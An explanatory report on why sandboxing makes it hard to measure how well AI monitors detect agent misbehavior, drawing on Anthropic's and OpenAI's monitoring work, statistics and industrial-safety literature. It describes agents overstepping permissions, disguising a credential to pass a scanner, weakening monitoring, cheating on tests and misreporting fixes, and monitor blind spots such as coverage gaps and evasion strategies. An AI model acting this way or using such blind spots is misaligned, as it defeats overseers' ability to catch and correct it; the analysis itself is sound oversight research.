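# Why strong prevention makes it harder to check whether AI detection controls work

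## How blocking misbehavior removes the evidence a detector needs

AI companies now let their models work as agents, which take a task from a user and then run commands, edit files and fetch web pages on their own, sometimes for hours. Occasionally an agent does something nobody wanted. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to run migrations against a production database.

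Developers use two kinds of safeguard against harmful actions by AI agents. Barriers stop many of these actions from taking effect, whatever the agent tries, and detectors look through the agent's behavior and flag what seems wrong. Each is there partly in case the other fails. But if the barriers stop almost every harmful action, very few get through for the detectors to catch, and nobody can tell from ordinary operation how many the detectors would miss. Network security, airport screening, process plants and payment fraud prevention have similar problems.

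### A coding agent, a sandbox and a monitor

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, has both safeguards. It can run inside a sandbox, an enclosure that the computer's operating system enforces. According to the product's documentation, *Sandboxing*, the sandbox sets limits on files and network connections in advance so that the user doesn't have to approve each command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the agent can read and write in its current working directory but cannot modify files elsewhere, and that it can reach the internet only through a proxy server that restricts which domains it may contact. Prevention means any barrier that stops an action from taking effect, whether a sandbox, a permission limit or a network block.

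A detector, or monitor, examines behavior and flags what looks like misbehavior. For AI agents it is often another AI model. Claude Code's auto mode relies on a live monitor, which judges an action before it runs and can stop it. An offline monitor reviews records of actions after they have run. (A live monitor that stops an action is acting as a barrier too, so some products are hard to sort into one box or the other.)

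Suppose a company runs a sandboxed agent a million times a year. In 600 of those runs, the agent makes one attempt to do something it should not, such as sending private files to an outside server. The sandbox blocks 594 of these attempts, and the other 6 get past it. An offline monitor then reads the records of all the runs, including the sandbox's log of blocked attempts.

A real case is an actual instance of misbehavior, rather than one that testers construct. Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real cases. The base rate is the share of all examined runs that are misbehavior, here 600 in a million without the sandbox and 6 in a million with it. Calibration means setting the monitor's scores and threshold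 to match how often misbehavior is present. With a well-calibrated monitor, about one in ten of the runs that score 10% are real cases.

### Too few cases to measure recall

Even if the monitor flags all six of the attempts that got past the sandbox in a year, the best possible result, its measured recall of 100% is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m)^n. A monitor that misses one case in five would still catch all six about 26% of the time.

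The same expression gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate. Setting (1 − m)^n equal to 0.05 gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the miss rate at which n catches without a miss would have only a 5% chance. Any higher miss rate would make the perfect record even less likely. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n when n is large. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this shortcut for medicine in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever somebody reports a series of operations with no complications. They give it for n above 30, and it is quite inaccurate for six cases.

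| Real cases, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate | Shortcut 3/n | Time to collect them at six a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% | 1 year |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 5 years |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% | about 10 years |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | about 50 years |

To show recall of at least 95%, the company needs 59 cases without a miss, which would take about ten years to collect. If the detector misses one, the company needs 93 cases in total, which would take fifteen and a half years. Without the sandbox, the agent would have produced 59 cases in about five weeks.

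A monitor also changes over ten years. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company strengthened its live monitor after Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, tested it with synthetic attacks in a two-week pilot. The revised monitor caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. After a change of that size, catches by the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one, so the count partly starts over.

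Anthropic faced this shortage when it first evaluated auto mode. It had 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions for measuring false positives, but only 52 real dangerous actions for measuring recall. Anthropic explains that such examples are scarce because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to capture and label the attempt. The monitor missed 17% of the 52, or about nine. With so few cases, the standard 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

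A run of catches can be combined with other evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the chance of events that have not happened yet, recommends putting everything else one knows into a prior distribution, the starting estimate that the data then adjust. It warns that a cautious upper bound may lead to poor decisions later, and that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results. The conflict shows when there are few cases. After six catches and no misses, a prior that treats every miss rate as equally likely gives an expected miss rate of 12.5%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 7%. A better prior for a monitor would have to come from constructed tests, which help only to the extent that the constructed cases resemble the real ones that get through.

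### The attempts that get past are a peculiar sample

An obvious way to find more cases is to check how many of the 594 blocked attempts in the sandbox's logs the monitor flagged. If the monitor flagged 582 of those (98%) and 2 of the 6 attempts that got past the sandbox, its overall recall is 584 out of 600, or about 97%, but its recall on the attempts that took effect is 33%. Blocked attempts outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so the monitor's poor result on the dangerous attempts has little effect on the overall figure.

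Misbehavior that gets past a sandbox is probably harder for a monitor to recognize than what the sandbox stops. A sandbox stops plain violations, such as a write outside the permitted directory or a connection to an unlisted server, and these are also easy to recognize. What gets past tends to use a route that the designers left open on purpose, where it looks much like ordinary work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the failures that led Anthropic to revise its containment designs occurred at trust boundaries and along permitted egress paths, the routes by which data may leave.

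Anthropic's monitor has trouble with this resemblance. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the monitor treated that as consent to overwrite the repository's history.

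A monitor's recall depends on the mix of cases it is tested on. The monitor that missed 17% of the real overeager actions missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. When Anthropic later reported a 7% miss rate on Apollo's attacks, it added that the figure "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". In an older example from network security, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson's 2000 article on software that watches computer systems for break-ins, reviewed a large evaluation that Lincoln Labs had run for DARPA, the US defense research agency. Detection rates fell sharply for previously unknown attacks.

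The gap is likely but not inevitable. If the sandbox crashed at random in one run out of a hundred, the attempts that got through would be a fair sample of all attempts, and the 98% would apply to them too. The size of the gap depends on how often the things that defeat the barrier also defeat the monitor. The 594 blocked attempts provide no evidence about that, and the other 6 provide only a little, because two catches out of six are compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

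Even that calculation assumes that the company knows about all six, but a case is counted only if someone or something noticed it. Anthropic collected its 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. An action that the employee and every later check missed would not appear in any test set. The measured recall would then be too high, and nobody could work out from the test set how large the error was.

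### A blocked attempt stops before it is complete

Blocked attempts are also weak evidence because they are incomplete. Suppose the agent tries to open a connection to an unlisted server and the sandbox refuses. The log now holds one refused connection, but the agent may have been about to send private files or just trying to download a software library. Its next few steps would have shown which, and the sandbox prevented them. A company that tunes its monitor on such logs will tune it to first steps, some of them mislabeled, although the attempts that matter most are the ones that went further.

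Before an analyst can say that a detector missed an intrusion, they have to decide how much data it should have needed to find it. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem, and assumed that an average intrusion would leave traces in ten records of a computer's activity log. If a barrier stops an intrusion after two records and the detector raises no alarm, both ways of handling the case are bad. Counting it as a miss penalizes the detector for evidence that never existed, and dropping it shrinks an already small set of test cases.

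In auto mode, a denial also changes the rest of the run. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent is told about the refusal and instructed to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. These rules are sensible for safety, but after the first refusal the agent knows it has been blocked, so the rest of the run can't show what it would have done without the block.

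Testers of security software sometimes turn off prevention during a test so that blocking doesn't cut the attack short. In 2022, the security company Red Canary took part in an evaluation in which staff of the research organization MITRE imitated the hacking group OilRig. The rules required participants to turn off all their software's prevention features. Red Canary set its automatic response tool to report the actions it would have taken without taking them. With prevention on, an early block would have left the defenders with no later stages to detect. Turning prevention off works in such a test because the attackers are fellow testers and the damage is simulated, but a company cannot do the same with its live agents.

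### Precision falls with the base rate

So far the trouble has been with measuring misses. The barrier also changes what the monitor's flags are worth. Take a monitor with a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and suppose that the sandbox alters neither. Precision is the number of real cases flagged divided by the number of all flags:

precision = (recall × real cases) / (recall × real cases + false-positive rate × harmless runs)

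Without the sandbox, the monitor flags 300 of the 600 real cases and about 999 of the 999,400 harmless runs. Its precision is about 23% (300 of 1,299 flags are real). With the sandbox, and excluding the attempts it blocks, the monitor flags 3 of the remaining 6 real cases and the same 999 harmless runs. Precision drops to about 0.3%, or one real case in more than 300 flags. To get back to 23%, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold.

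This is the base-rate fallacy, which means judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson calculated its effect for a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are genuine. Reducing recall to 70% lowers that only to 58%. But at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are genuine, even with perfect recall. When the target is rare, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate and hardly on recall, so an operator who sees precision collapse learns almost nothing about how much the detector misses.

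People pay less attention to alarms when many of them are false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but cited research from power stations, ships and similar settings that suggested most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. Even without false alarms, people find it hard to stay alert for rare events. Anthropic describes a study with 1,053 paid testers in which people approving an agent's commands caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

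The other response is to make the monitor less sensitive, which lowers recall. In auto mode, a fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of real dangerous ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first has flagged, which reduces false positives to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Anthropic could measure the increase in misses because it had 52 cases to count. A company that lowers its monitor's sensitivity when real cases have nearly vanished gets a shorter queue immediately, but may not learn for years how many more dangerous actions the monitor misses.

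Calibration suffers for the same reason. Suppose that, before the sandbox, a certain monitor score meant an even chance of misbehavior. With a hundredth as many real cases and the same number of harmless runs, that score now means about a 1% chance. The company could correct the scores with simple arithmetic if it knew the new base rate and the remaining cases scored like the earlier ones. But to know the base rate, it would need to know how many cases the monitor misses.

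### What a year without alerts can mean

Suppose the company counts only alerts about actions that took effect, and finds none for the whole year. The agent may have attempted nothing, the sandbox may have blocked every attempt, or some attempts may have got through without the monitor flagging them. The third explanation is plausible if the monitor is poor. If six attempts got through, a monitor with a recall of 10% would flag none of them in 53% of years.

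Axelsson also calculated the counterpart of precision, the probability that behavior is harmless when no alarm has sounded. When misbehavior is rare, this probability is close to 1 whatever the detector's recall. In the example, a monitor that had been broken all year and flagged nothing would leave 999,400 harmless runs and 6 harmful ones, so 99.9994% of unflagged runs would be harmless, compared with 100% for a perfect monitor. The user of a detector can therefore relax when it is quiet, which was Axelsson's question. But the high probability is little help in judging the detector, because it comes almost entirely from the rarity of misbehavior and would be nearly as high without the detector.

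*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tests a monitor on 400 attack dialogues for each of its case studies, under conditions in which the monitor detects every violation by construction. The attack success rate is 0% throughout, but it would be 0% whether the agent went along with every attack or ignored them all. The paper therefore separately reports how often the agent actually commits the violation, using records made without the monitor's intervention. Such records are easy to make in a laboratory, but making them in live operation would require letting the violations happen.

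Writers on industrial accidents described the same problem decades ago. Cook (1998), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, observes that there are many more opportunities for failure than accidents because designed safety components block most failures early. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, argues that layered defenses make a system "opaque to those who control it". He adds that managers get quick, clear feedback on production, while feedback on safety is mostly negative, intermittent and often deceptive, and may become compelling only after a major accident.

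Rasmussen (1997) argues in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that defenses that back one another up tend to decay over time under steady pressure to save money. A breach of one defense "has no immediate, visible effect", so people may not notice it. Rasmussen had ferries and chemical plants in mind, but most of the argument also applies to a monitor behind a good sandbox, because the monitor can fail without any immediate, visible effect.

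### Which barriers leave a record

How much evidence blocking removes depends on the kind of barrier. Some barriers deny an attempt that the agent visibly makes. In the sandbox Anthropic described in 2025, for example, if the agent tries to reach something outside the limits, the user is notified immediately and can decide whether to allow it. Each denial can be logged. In the example, the 594 log entries show that the agent does attempt forbidden things, so the silent year can't be explained by the agent never trying. The company can also run its monitor on these entries, though they may be fragmentary and easy to flag.

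Other barriers remove the opportunity to misbehave. In the version of Claude Code that runs on the web, sensitive credentials such as signing keys never enter the sandbox. When the agent sends code to GitHub, a proxy outside the sandbox checks the request and only then attaches the real credential. This is strong protection, since an agent cannot leak a key it never holds, but it also leaves no attempts to record. If the company in the example replaced every denial with this kind of barrier, the same 594 harms would still be prevented, but the log would be empty. Nobody could tell afterward whether the agent would have misused the key.

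Some denials do leave records. Anthropic, for example, describes three actions that its monitor blocked inside the company. In one, an agent was about to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. In another, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, someone had asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. These cases are good evidence that dangerous attempts occur in ordinary work and that the monitor stops some of them. They are very weak evidence about the monitor's recall, because a list of blocked actions leaves out any that the monitor missed.

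Counts of denials are even weaker evidence. The same article reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a denial, and cites this as a sign that the monitor is working. It may be, but at the 0.4% false-positive rate Anthropic measured earlier, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial, if the errors are independent. False positives alone could therefore account for the whole figure. Someone has to review the blocked actions before the figure can be much evidence that the monitor works.

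### Whether good prevention makes detection unimportant

One could object that if the sandbox stops 99% of attempts, it hardly matters that nobody knows how good the monitor is, and a company should spend its money on the sandbox.

The numbers largely support this. Without the sandbox, all 600 attempts would take effect, and the monitor, with its overall recall of 97%, would miss 16 of them. With the sandbox, 6 take effect and the monitor misses 4. Missed attempts fall by three quarters, even though the monitor's recall on the remaining attempts is only 33%. The sandbox also prevents the harm from 582 attempts that an offline monitor would have flagged only after they had run. With the sandbox in place, the monitor's only contribution in an ordinary year is to flag two incidents.

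Weakening the barrier to learn about the detector would therefore do more harm than good. If the company loosened the sandbox until it blocked only 90% of attempts, 60 would get past in a year. That would be enough in principle to show recall of 95% if the monitor caught them all. But if recall stayed at one third, the company would have 40 missed incidents instead of 4, and would only have confirmed that the monitor was poor. Prevention and detection both make the company safer, and they conflict only because blocking attempts limits what the company can learn about the detector.

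The objection wrongly treats the 99% as permanent. Barriers fail, as the revisions that InfoQ reports at Anthropic illustrate, and while a barrier is down the monitor may be the only control left. If a configuration error disables the sandbox for a month, about 50 attempts take effect. These are representative of all attempts, so a monitor with 97% recall misses one or two. But suppose instead that the sandbox still works and the agent makes 50 attempts through a permitted route that nobody thought of. If the monitor does as badly on these as it did on the original six, it misses about 33. The monitor would therefore catch between 17 and 49 incidents in the bad month, compared with two in a normal year, and the company cannot tell from its records of the good years which end of that range to expect.

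Rasmussen notes in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* that a separate risk-management program has no visible results when it succeeds, so it tends to be cut early under economic pressure. A monitor that produces 300 false flags for each real one and has caught only two real cases all year is an easy target for the same cuts. Rasmussen proposed giving managers visible indicators of how well their risk management is performing, because the absence of accidents can't serve as one. For a monitor, those indicators have to come from evidence beyond the few real cases that arise in ordinary operation.

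## What OpenAI's monitor shows when it finds no severe cases

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Over five months, the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised no alerts at its highest severity level in real use. How strongly this suggests that severe misbehavior was rare depends on the monitor's recall, but OpenAI said it could not yet measure miss rates confidently on open-ended real traffic.

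### What the monitor reads and who sees its alerts

OpenAI's internal agents are a sensitive case because they can reach some company systems, read the documentation and code behind safeguards, and sometimes try to change those safeguards (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). OpenAI watches them with an offline monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its reasoning models. The monitor reads the whole conversation, including the user's messages, the developer's instructions, and the agent's commands and their results. It also reads the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes out before it acts.

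The monitor reviews each run within 30 minutes after it ends, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts staff to suspicious cases. People see only the conversations that look problematic, which OpenAI says helps limit human review of employees' work. The drawback is that nobody reads problematic conversations that the monitor fails to flag. According to OpenAI, less than 0.1% of traffic falls outside the monitor's coverage, mostly from custom or local setups.

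About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed them. In one, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, some disguised, before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this. After it reworded them, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

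Many of the moderate alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke or imitate misbehavior to test the safeguards. These are seeded tests, meaning constructed cases placed in a detector's normal stream of work. The alerts on them show that the monitor was running and could recognize some misbehavior, so a monitor that was broken all along can't explain the absence of severe alerts. Calculating recall from these tests would also require knowing how many red-team conversations the monitor failed to flag.

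### What zero severe alerts can support

The rate of severe alerts is the true rate of severe cases multiplied by the monitor's recall on them. So the true rate is the alert rate divided by recall:

true rate = rate of flagged cases / recall

If the monitor raises no severe alerts over the whole period, the 3/n shortcut gives a 95% upper bound of about three expected alerts for that period. If we assume 20 million runs for illustration, the bound on the true rate depends on recall as follows.

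| Recall on severe cases | Upper bound on expected severe cases | As a rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 50% | 6 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 10% | 30 | 1 in 670,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 1 in 67,000 |

If the monitor's recall is even 10%, finding no severe cases in so many runs shows that severe misbehavior was very rare per run. But a company worried about sabotage probably cares more about the number of cases than the rate, and monitoring more runs doesn't put a tighter limit on that number. With 10% recall, finding no severe cases is compatible with 30 having occurred, whether the monitor checked 20 million runs or 200 million.

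OpenAI has some evidence for the top row. In a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, the latest monitor performed perfectly. But OpenAI noted that the test was easier for the monitor than real deployment in several respects, so recall on real sabotage could be much lower.

The table also assumes that missing one severe case doesn't make the monitor more likely to miss another. That may be wrong for the rare, serious misalignment that OpenAI designed the highest level for, such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim. The model might conceal its aim in much the same way every time, so a monitor that missed the first instance would probably miss the rest. Recall on that kind of scheming would then be close to zero, and the absence of alerts would put almost no limit on how often it happened.

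The count can also miss a severe case if the monitor flags it but grades it too low. If the monitor flags 80% of severe cases and gives half of those the right level, its recall at the highest level is only 40%. Human review of the moderate alerts should correct some of these errors, but the count still depends on where the company sets the threshold for a severe case. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes two later incidents in which agents had weakened OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI rated both below P0, the highest level and the only one that pages its Security team immediately.

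### Estimating what two detectors both miss

OpenAI offered one comparison that bears directly on recall. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported through internal channels, as well as incidents that nobody had reported. Employees are in effect a second detector, and comparing what two detectors found can sometimes give an estimate of how many cases both missed.

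The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Ecologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them and release them. Later they catch a second batch and check what share of it carries marks. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. For misbehavior, let n1 be the number of real cases that the monitor flags, n2 the number that employees report, and m the number that appear on both lists. The share of employees' cases that the monitor also flagged, m / n2, is an estimate of the monitor's recall. The estimated total number of cases is then:

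N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Suppose there were 400 real cases. The monitor flags 200, employees report 40, and 20 cases are on both lists. The formula correctly gives a total of 200 × 40 / 20 = 400, which puts the monitor's recall at 50%. Together the two detectors found 220 different cases, so we can estimate that both missed 180 without having seen any of those 180.

This works only if the two detectors are independent, meaning that employees are equally likely to catch a case whether or not the monitor catches it. Suppose that 200 of the 400 cases are obvious and 200 are subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones, and employees report 20 cases, all of them obvious. Then n1 is 200, n2 is 20 and m is 20, so the formula gives a total of 200 cases and perfect recall, but true recall is 50%. If there were 2,000 subtle cases instead of 200, the formula would give the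 same results, but true recall would be about 9%.

The size of the error has a simple form. Let a be the chance that the monitor catches a particular case and b the chance that employees do. On average, and with enough cases, the estimate is off by this factor:

estimated N / true N ≈ (average of a × average of b) / (average of a × b)

In the example, the monitor's average chance of catching a case is 50% and the employees' is 5%, so the numerator is 2.5%. The average of the product is 5%, because the employees catch only cases that the monitor was certain to catch. The estimate is therefore half the true number. Whenever the same cases are easy for both detectors, the formula underestimates the number of cases and overestimates recall.

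Including a few subtle cases on the lists doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the monitor also catches 20% of the subtle cases, which brings its true recall to 60%, and employees report 2 subtle cases as well as the 20 obvious ones. On average, the monitor will have flagged 20.4 of those 22 cases, so the estimated recall is about 93%.

OpenAI's result has the same form as the example with perfect recall. Because the monitor flagged every reported case, m equals n2, so they cancel and the estimated total is the number of cases the monitor found. The incidents that only the monitor found are evidence that employees miss some, but they don't help estimate how many the monitor misses. A small number of reports would weaken the comparison further. Even if the detectors were independent and the monitor had flagged all of 20 reports, a miss rate of up to 14% would still be within the 95% bound.

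GovAI, an AI governance research institute, objects in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that the match "tells us little if employees only catch obvious cases". The criticism is fair, but employees and the monitor don't look for exactly the same things. An engineer may report an agent because a file has disappeared, without having read anything suspicious in the conversation. Reports prompted by damage are probably more independent of the monitor than reports prompted by a strange message. OpenAI could compare the monitor with only those prompted by damage, although a competent saboteur would try to leave no visible damage.

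### Finding a more independent second detector

A second AI monitor is an obvious way to check the first. One reader of OpenAI's March post worried that a scheming model might not report itself if OpenAI used the same model as its monitor. The post's author agreed that collusion was a concern and replied that in practice OpenAI checks every run several times with different monitors, including older models. This makes collusion harder, but two language models that read the same text may still find the same cases difficult. Close agreement between them could mean that both have high recall or that they share a blind spot.

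By late October 2026, OpenAI had a more varied set of monitors. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers that come before the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation. Activation probes check a model's internal signals for signs of misbehavior, so they may catch some cases that look harmless in the text. For capture-recapture, though, the probes would have to examine runs whether or not another layer had flagged them. If one layer sees only the runs another passes on, the setup itself makes their catches overlap.

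A random audit avoids the problem of obvious cases. The formula works if one of the two detectors is equally likely to catch every case, even if the other catches some kinds of cases more often than others. Suppose reviewers read a random 10% of all runs and recognize every real case in them. On average they find 40 of the 400 cases, 20 obvious and 20 subtle. The monitor has flagged only the 20 obvious ones, so the formula gives 200 × 40 / 20 = 400, the right answer.

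But 10% of 20 million runs is two million conversations, and the reviewers would have to recognize the subtle cases. They could skip the runs the monitor had flagged, but if it had missed 200 cases in 20 million runs, they would still have to read about 100,000 conversations to find each one. OpenAI's October account lists audits of current internal traffic among its evaluation methods, along with red-teaming and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. An audit can estimate recall only if people read conversations selected without the monitor, or if the audit corrects for the monitor's effect on the selection.

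### Whether written reasoning would reveal a plan

Another reader of the March post called employee reports a low bar and asked how OpenAI tested its monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The author replied that the model would first have to come up with such an attack. Current models seem unable to control what they write in their chains of thought, so the author expected that in the near term monitors would detect a model considering or planning one. The author also said red-teaming the monitor was now a high priority.

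If this is right, the absence of severe alerts is much better evidence than the table suggests. Scheming takes planning, and if models plan in writing, severe cases would be among the easier ones to catch.

In the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues provide some support. They gave a monitor different parts of an agent's output and scored it by multiplying its recall by the share of harmless cases it left unflagged. Random guessing scores 0.25. Unlike precision, this score doesn't fall just because real cases become rarer.

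Monitors that read only the chain of thought did significantly better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and further reinforcement learning (training by reward) did not materially reduce the scores. But monitors performed poorly when they had only actions or short chains of thought. The paper describes most current models as "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable".

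In one of the tests, Guan and colleagues gave models coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so any model that passed the automatic checks must have cheated. In one example, the model wrote that it could attempt a trick and that this was arguably cheating. In another, the model cheated and told the user it had made the fix, but its reasoning contained no sign that it was doing anything wrong.

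An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 fits the author's argument better. An internal model working on a long task disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the model stated this purpose openly in its reasoning and its comments. This shows that a model can write down its plan to evade a safeguard, but not that models usually do. If another model had done the same without writing about it, OpenAI would have been less likely to find out.

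The author's reply also applies only to misbehavior that the model recognizes as misbehavior. An agent that wrongly believes it has permission has nothing to hide and may write nothing suspicious. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its own monitor were of this kind, because they depended on whether the user had consented. These cases may be less sinister than scheming, but the harm, such as a deleted database, is the same.

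Better training may also make monitors harder to test, as sandboxing does, and unlike a sandbox it leaves no log of blocked attempts. Guan and colleagues warn that better-aligned models may misbehave too rarely for anyone to measure directly how well monitors detect misbehavior. They left a few evaluations out of their own comparisons because some models had not shown enough of the target behavior. As a partial substitute, they propose neutral tests, such as whether a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning which theorem the model used to solve a problem. In current models, scores on these tests correlate to some extent with scores on misbehavior.

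### Later figures on coverage and new models

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside check of part of OpenAI's system in the summer of 2026. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, carried it out. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. One of their main aims was to estimate how much agent activity the company monitors. Their findings apply to the system as it was on and before July 21.

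*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports an estimate that 99.2% of traffic from OpenAI's internal Codex coding agents was eligible for monitoring. Across all agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models, the estimate was between 75% and 94%. From May to July, however, a gap kept about 10% of eligible Codex traffic from reaching the monitor, so the monitor covered about 89% of Codex traffic. OpenAI staff had noticed the gap before the exercise and fixed it during the exercise.

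These estimates show that coverage can fall well below its nominal level for months. The March figure of 99.9% may still have been correct, since the estimates cover a later period and may count traffic differently. If misbehavior is equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, overall recall is coverage multiplied by recall on what the monitor reads, so at 89% coverage, a monitor that catches 90% of the cases it reads would catch only about 80% of all cases. Unmonitored traffic produces no alerts, so the record looks as clean as before, or slightly cleaner.

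Earlier models tended to stop at a sandbox or a similar limit, but the model that got past the scanner in the July disclosure kept looking for ways around such limits. OpenAI's tests before deployment missed this behavior, and the company discovered it during a limited, monitored rollout. A new model can misbehave severely more often than earlier ones, and in different ways. The five months before March in which the monitor found no severe cases were therefore weak evidence about this model, however good the monitor was.

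OpenAI paused the model and rebuilt parts of its monitoring to track where a whole session was heading, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. It then restored limited access, and in July it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since. Like the March record, that report covers only what OpenAI noticed, and it covers a much shorter period. OpenAI also adjusted the new controls during those weeks to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so the clean record spans more than one version of the monitor.

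## How Anthropic measures its monitors with constructed attacks

Anthropic also runs offline monitors on the agents its staff use and publishes figures for the monitors' recall. These figures come mostly from constructed attacks, which are records of harmful runs that people or AI models produced to test the monitors. A developer can make as many of these as it likes, even if its agents rarely misbehave and its sandbox is good. But real attacks may be harder to recognize than constructed ones, and a flag helps only if it reaches someone who acts on it.

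### Making an attack and scoring the monitor

The record of an agent's run is a text containing the user's request, the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. Testers can therefore produce a record of sabotage without any sabotage taking place. For some of the tests in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had a model make up the results of the agent's commands. It also used runs from Control Arena, a set of simulated work environments in which researchers have agents attempt harmful tasks. Finally, it chose five real runs that had offered good opportunities for harm and edited their records by hand to include an attack.

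Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two more methods. Anthropic tested a monitor on model organisms, models that researchers have trained to misbehave. It also took a model that lacked the usual refusals and told it to play a misaligned agent and reason about high-stakes work, such as changes to infrastructure.

The monitor reads each record as if it were ordinary work and either flags it or doesn't. Since the testers know every record contains an attack, recall is the share the monitor flags. They also run the monitor on ordinary traffic, which is presumably almost all harmless, to see how many flags they would have to sort through.

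A developer can test two versions of a monitor on the same attacks, so it doesn't have to collect new ones after every change. In April, Anthropic compared a monitor that answered immediately with a newer version that reasoned first. On 69 runs in which Mythos Preview had achieved a side objective in a Linux benchmark, recall rose from 70% to 93%. The share of internal traffic that the monitor flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 1%.

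### Recall on different kinds of attack

In February, Anthropic had one monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.5, for its staff's use of Claude Code. By April it had two, both built on Claude Opus 4.6. The completion-only monitor reads what the agent writes at a single step, including its reasoning. The other, which this report calls the full-context monitor, also reads the prompt, which contains the conversation up to that step.

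| Report and monitor | Constructed attacks | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| February | 187 synthetic runs with subtle attacks | 91% |
| February | 37 simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | 100% |
| February | 46 other attacks in Control Arena | 98% |
| February | 5 real runs edited by hand | 5 of 5 |
| April, completion-only | Single steps of synthetic reasoning | 72% |
| April, completion-only | Benchmark conversations selected for stealth | 96% |
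| April, full-context | Synthetic runs with dangerous or scheming behavior | 100% |
| April, full-context | A hard benchmark of 20 cases | 87% |
| April, full-context | Best strategy devised by a human tester | about 0% |

With 187 records, a recall of 91% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 95%. That is much narrower than the interval Anthropic could get from its 52 real dangerous actions in auto mode. But there are only five edited real runs, which are probably the closest of the February tests to the monitor's inputs in real use. The monitor caught all five, but with so few runs, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 45%.

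In April, recall depended heavily on who made the attack and how. The full-context monitor flagged every synthetic run but almost none of the attacks that used the human tester's best strategy. There is no obvious way to average these results. If 95% of real attacks resembled a set on which the monitor has 97% recall, and the rest used the tester's best strategy, overall recall would be about 92%. With an even split, it would be about 49%. The right mix is unknown because the real cases needed to estimate it are missing.

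Constructed records can also be too short. When testers put a long stretch of harmless work before the attacks in the hard benchmark, the full-context monitor's recall fell from 87% to 63%. With harmless work both before and after the attacks, it fell to 32%. Anthropic considers the last condition less like its own setup, because its own monitor reads a long run many times as the run progresses.

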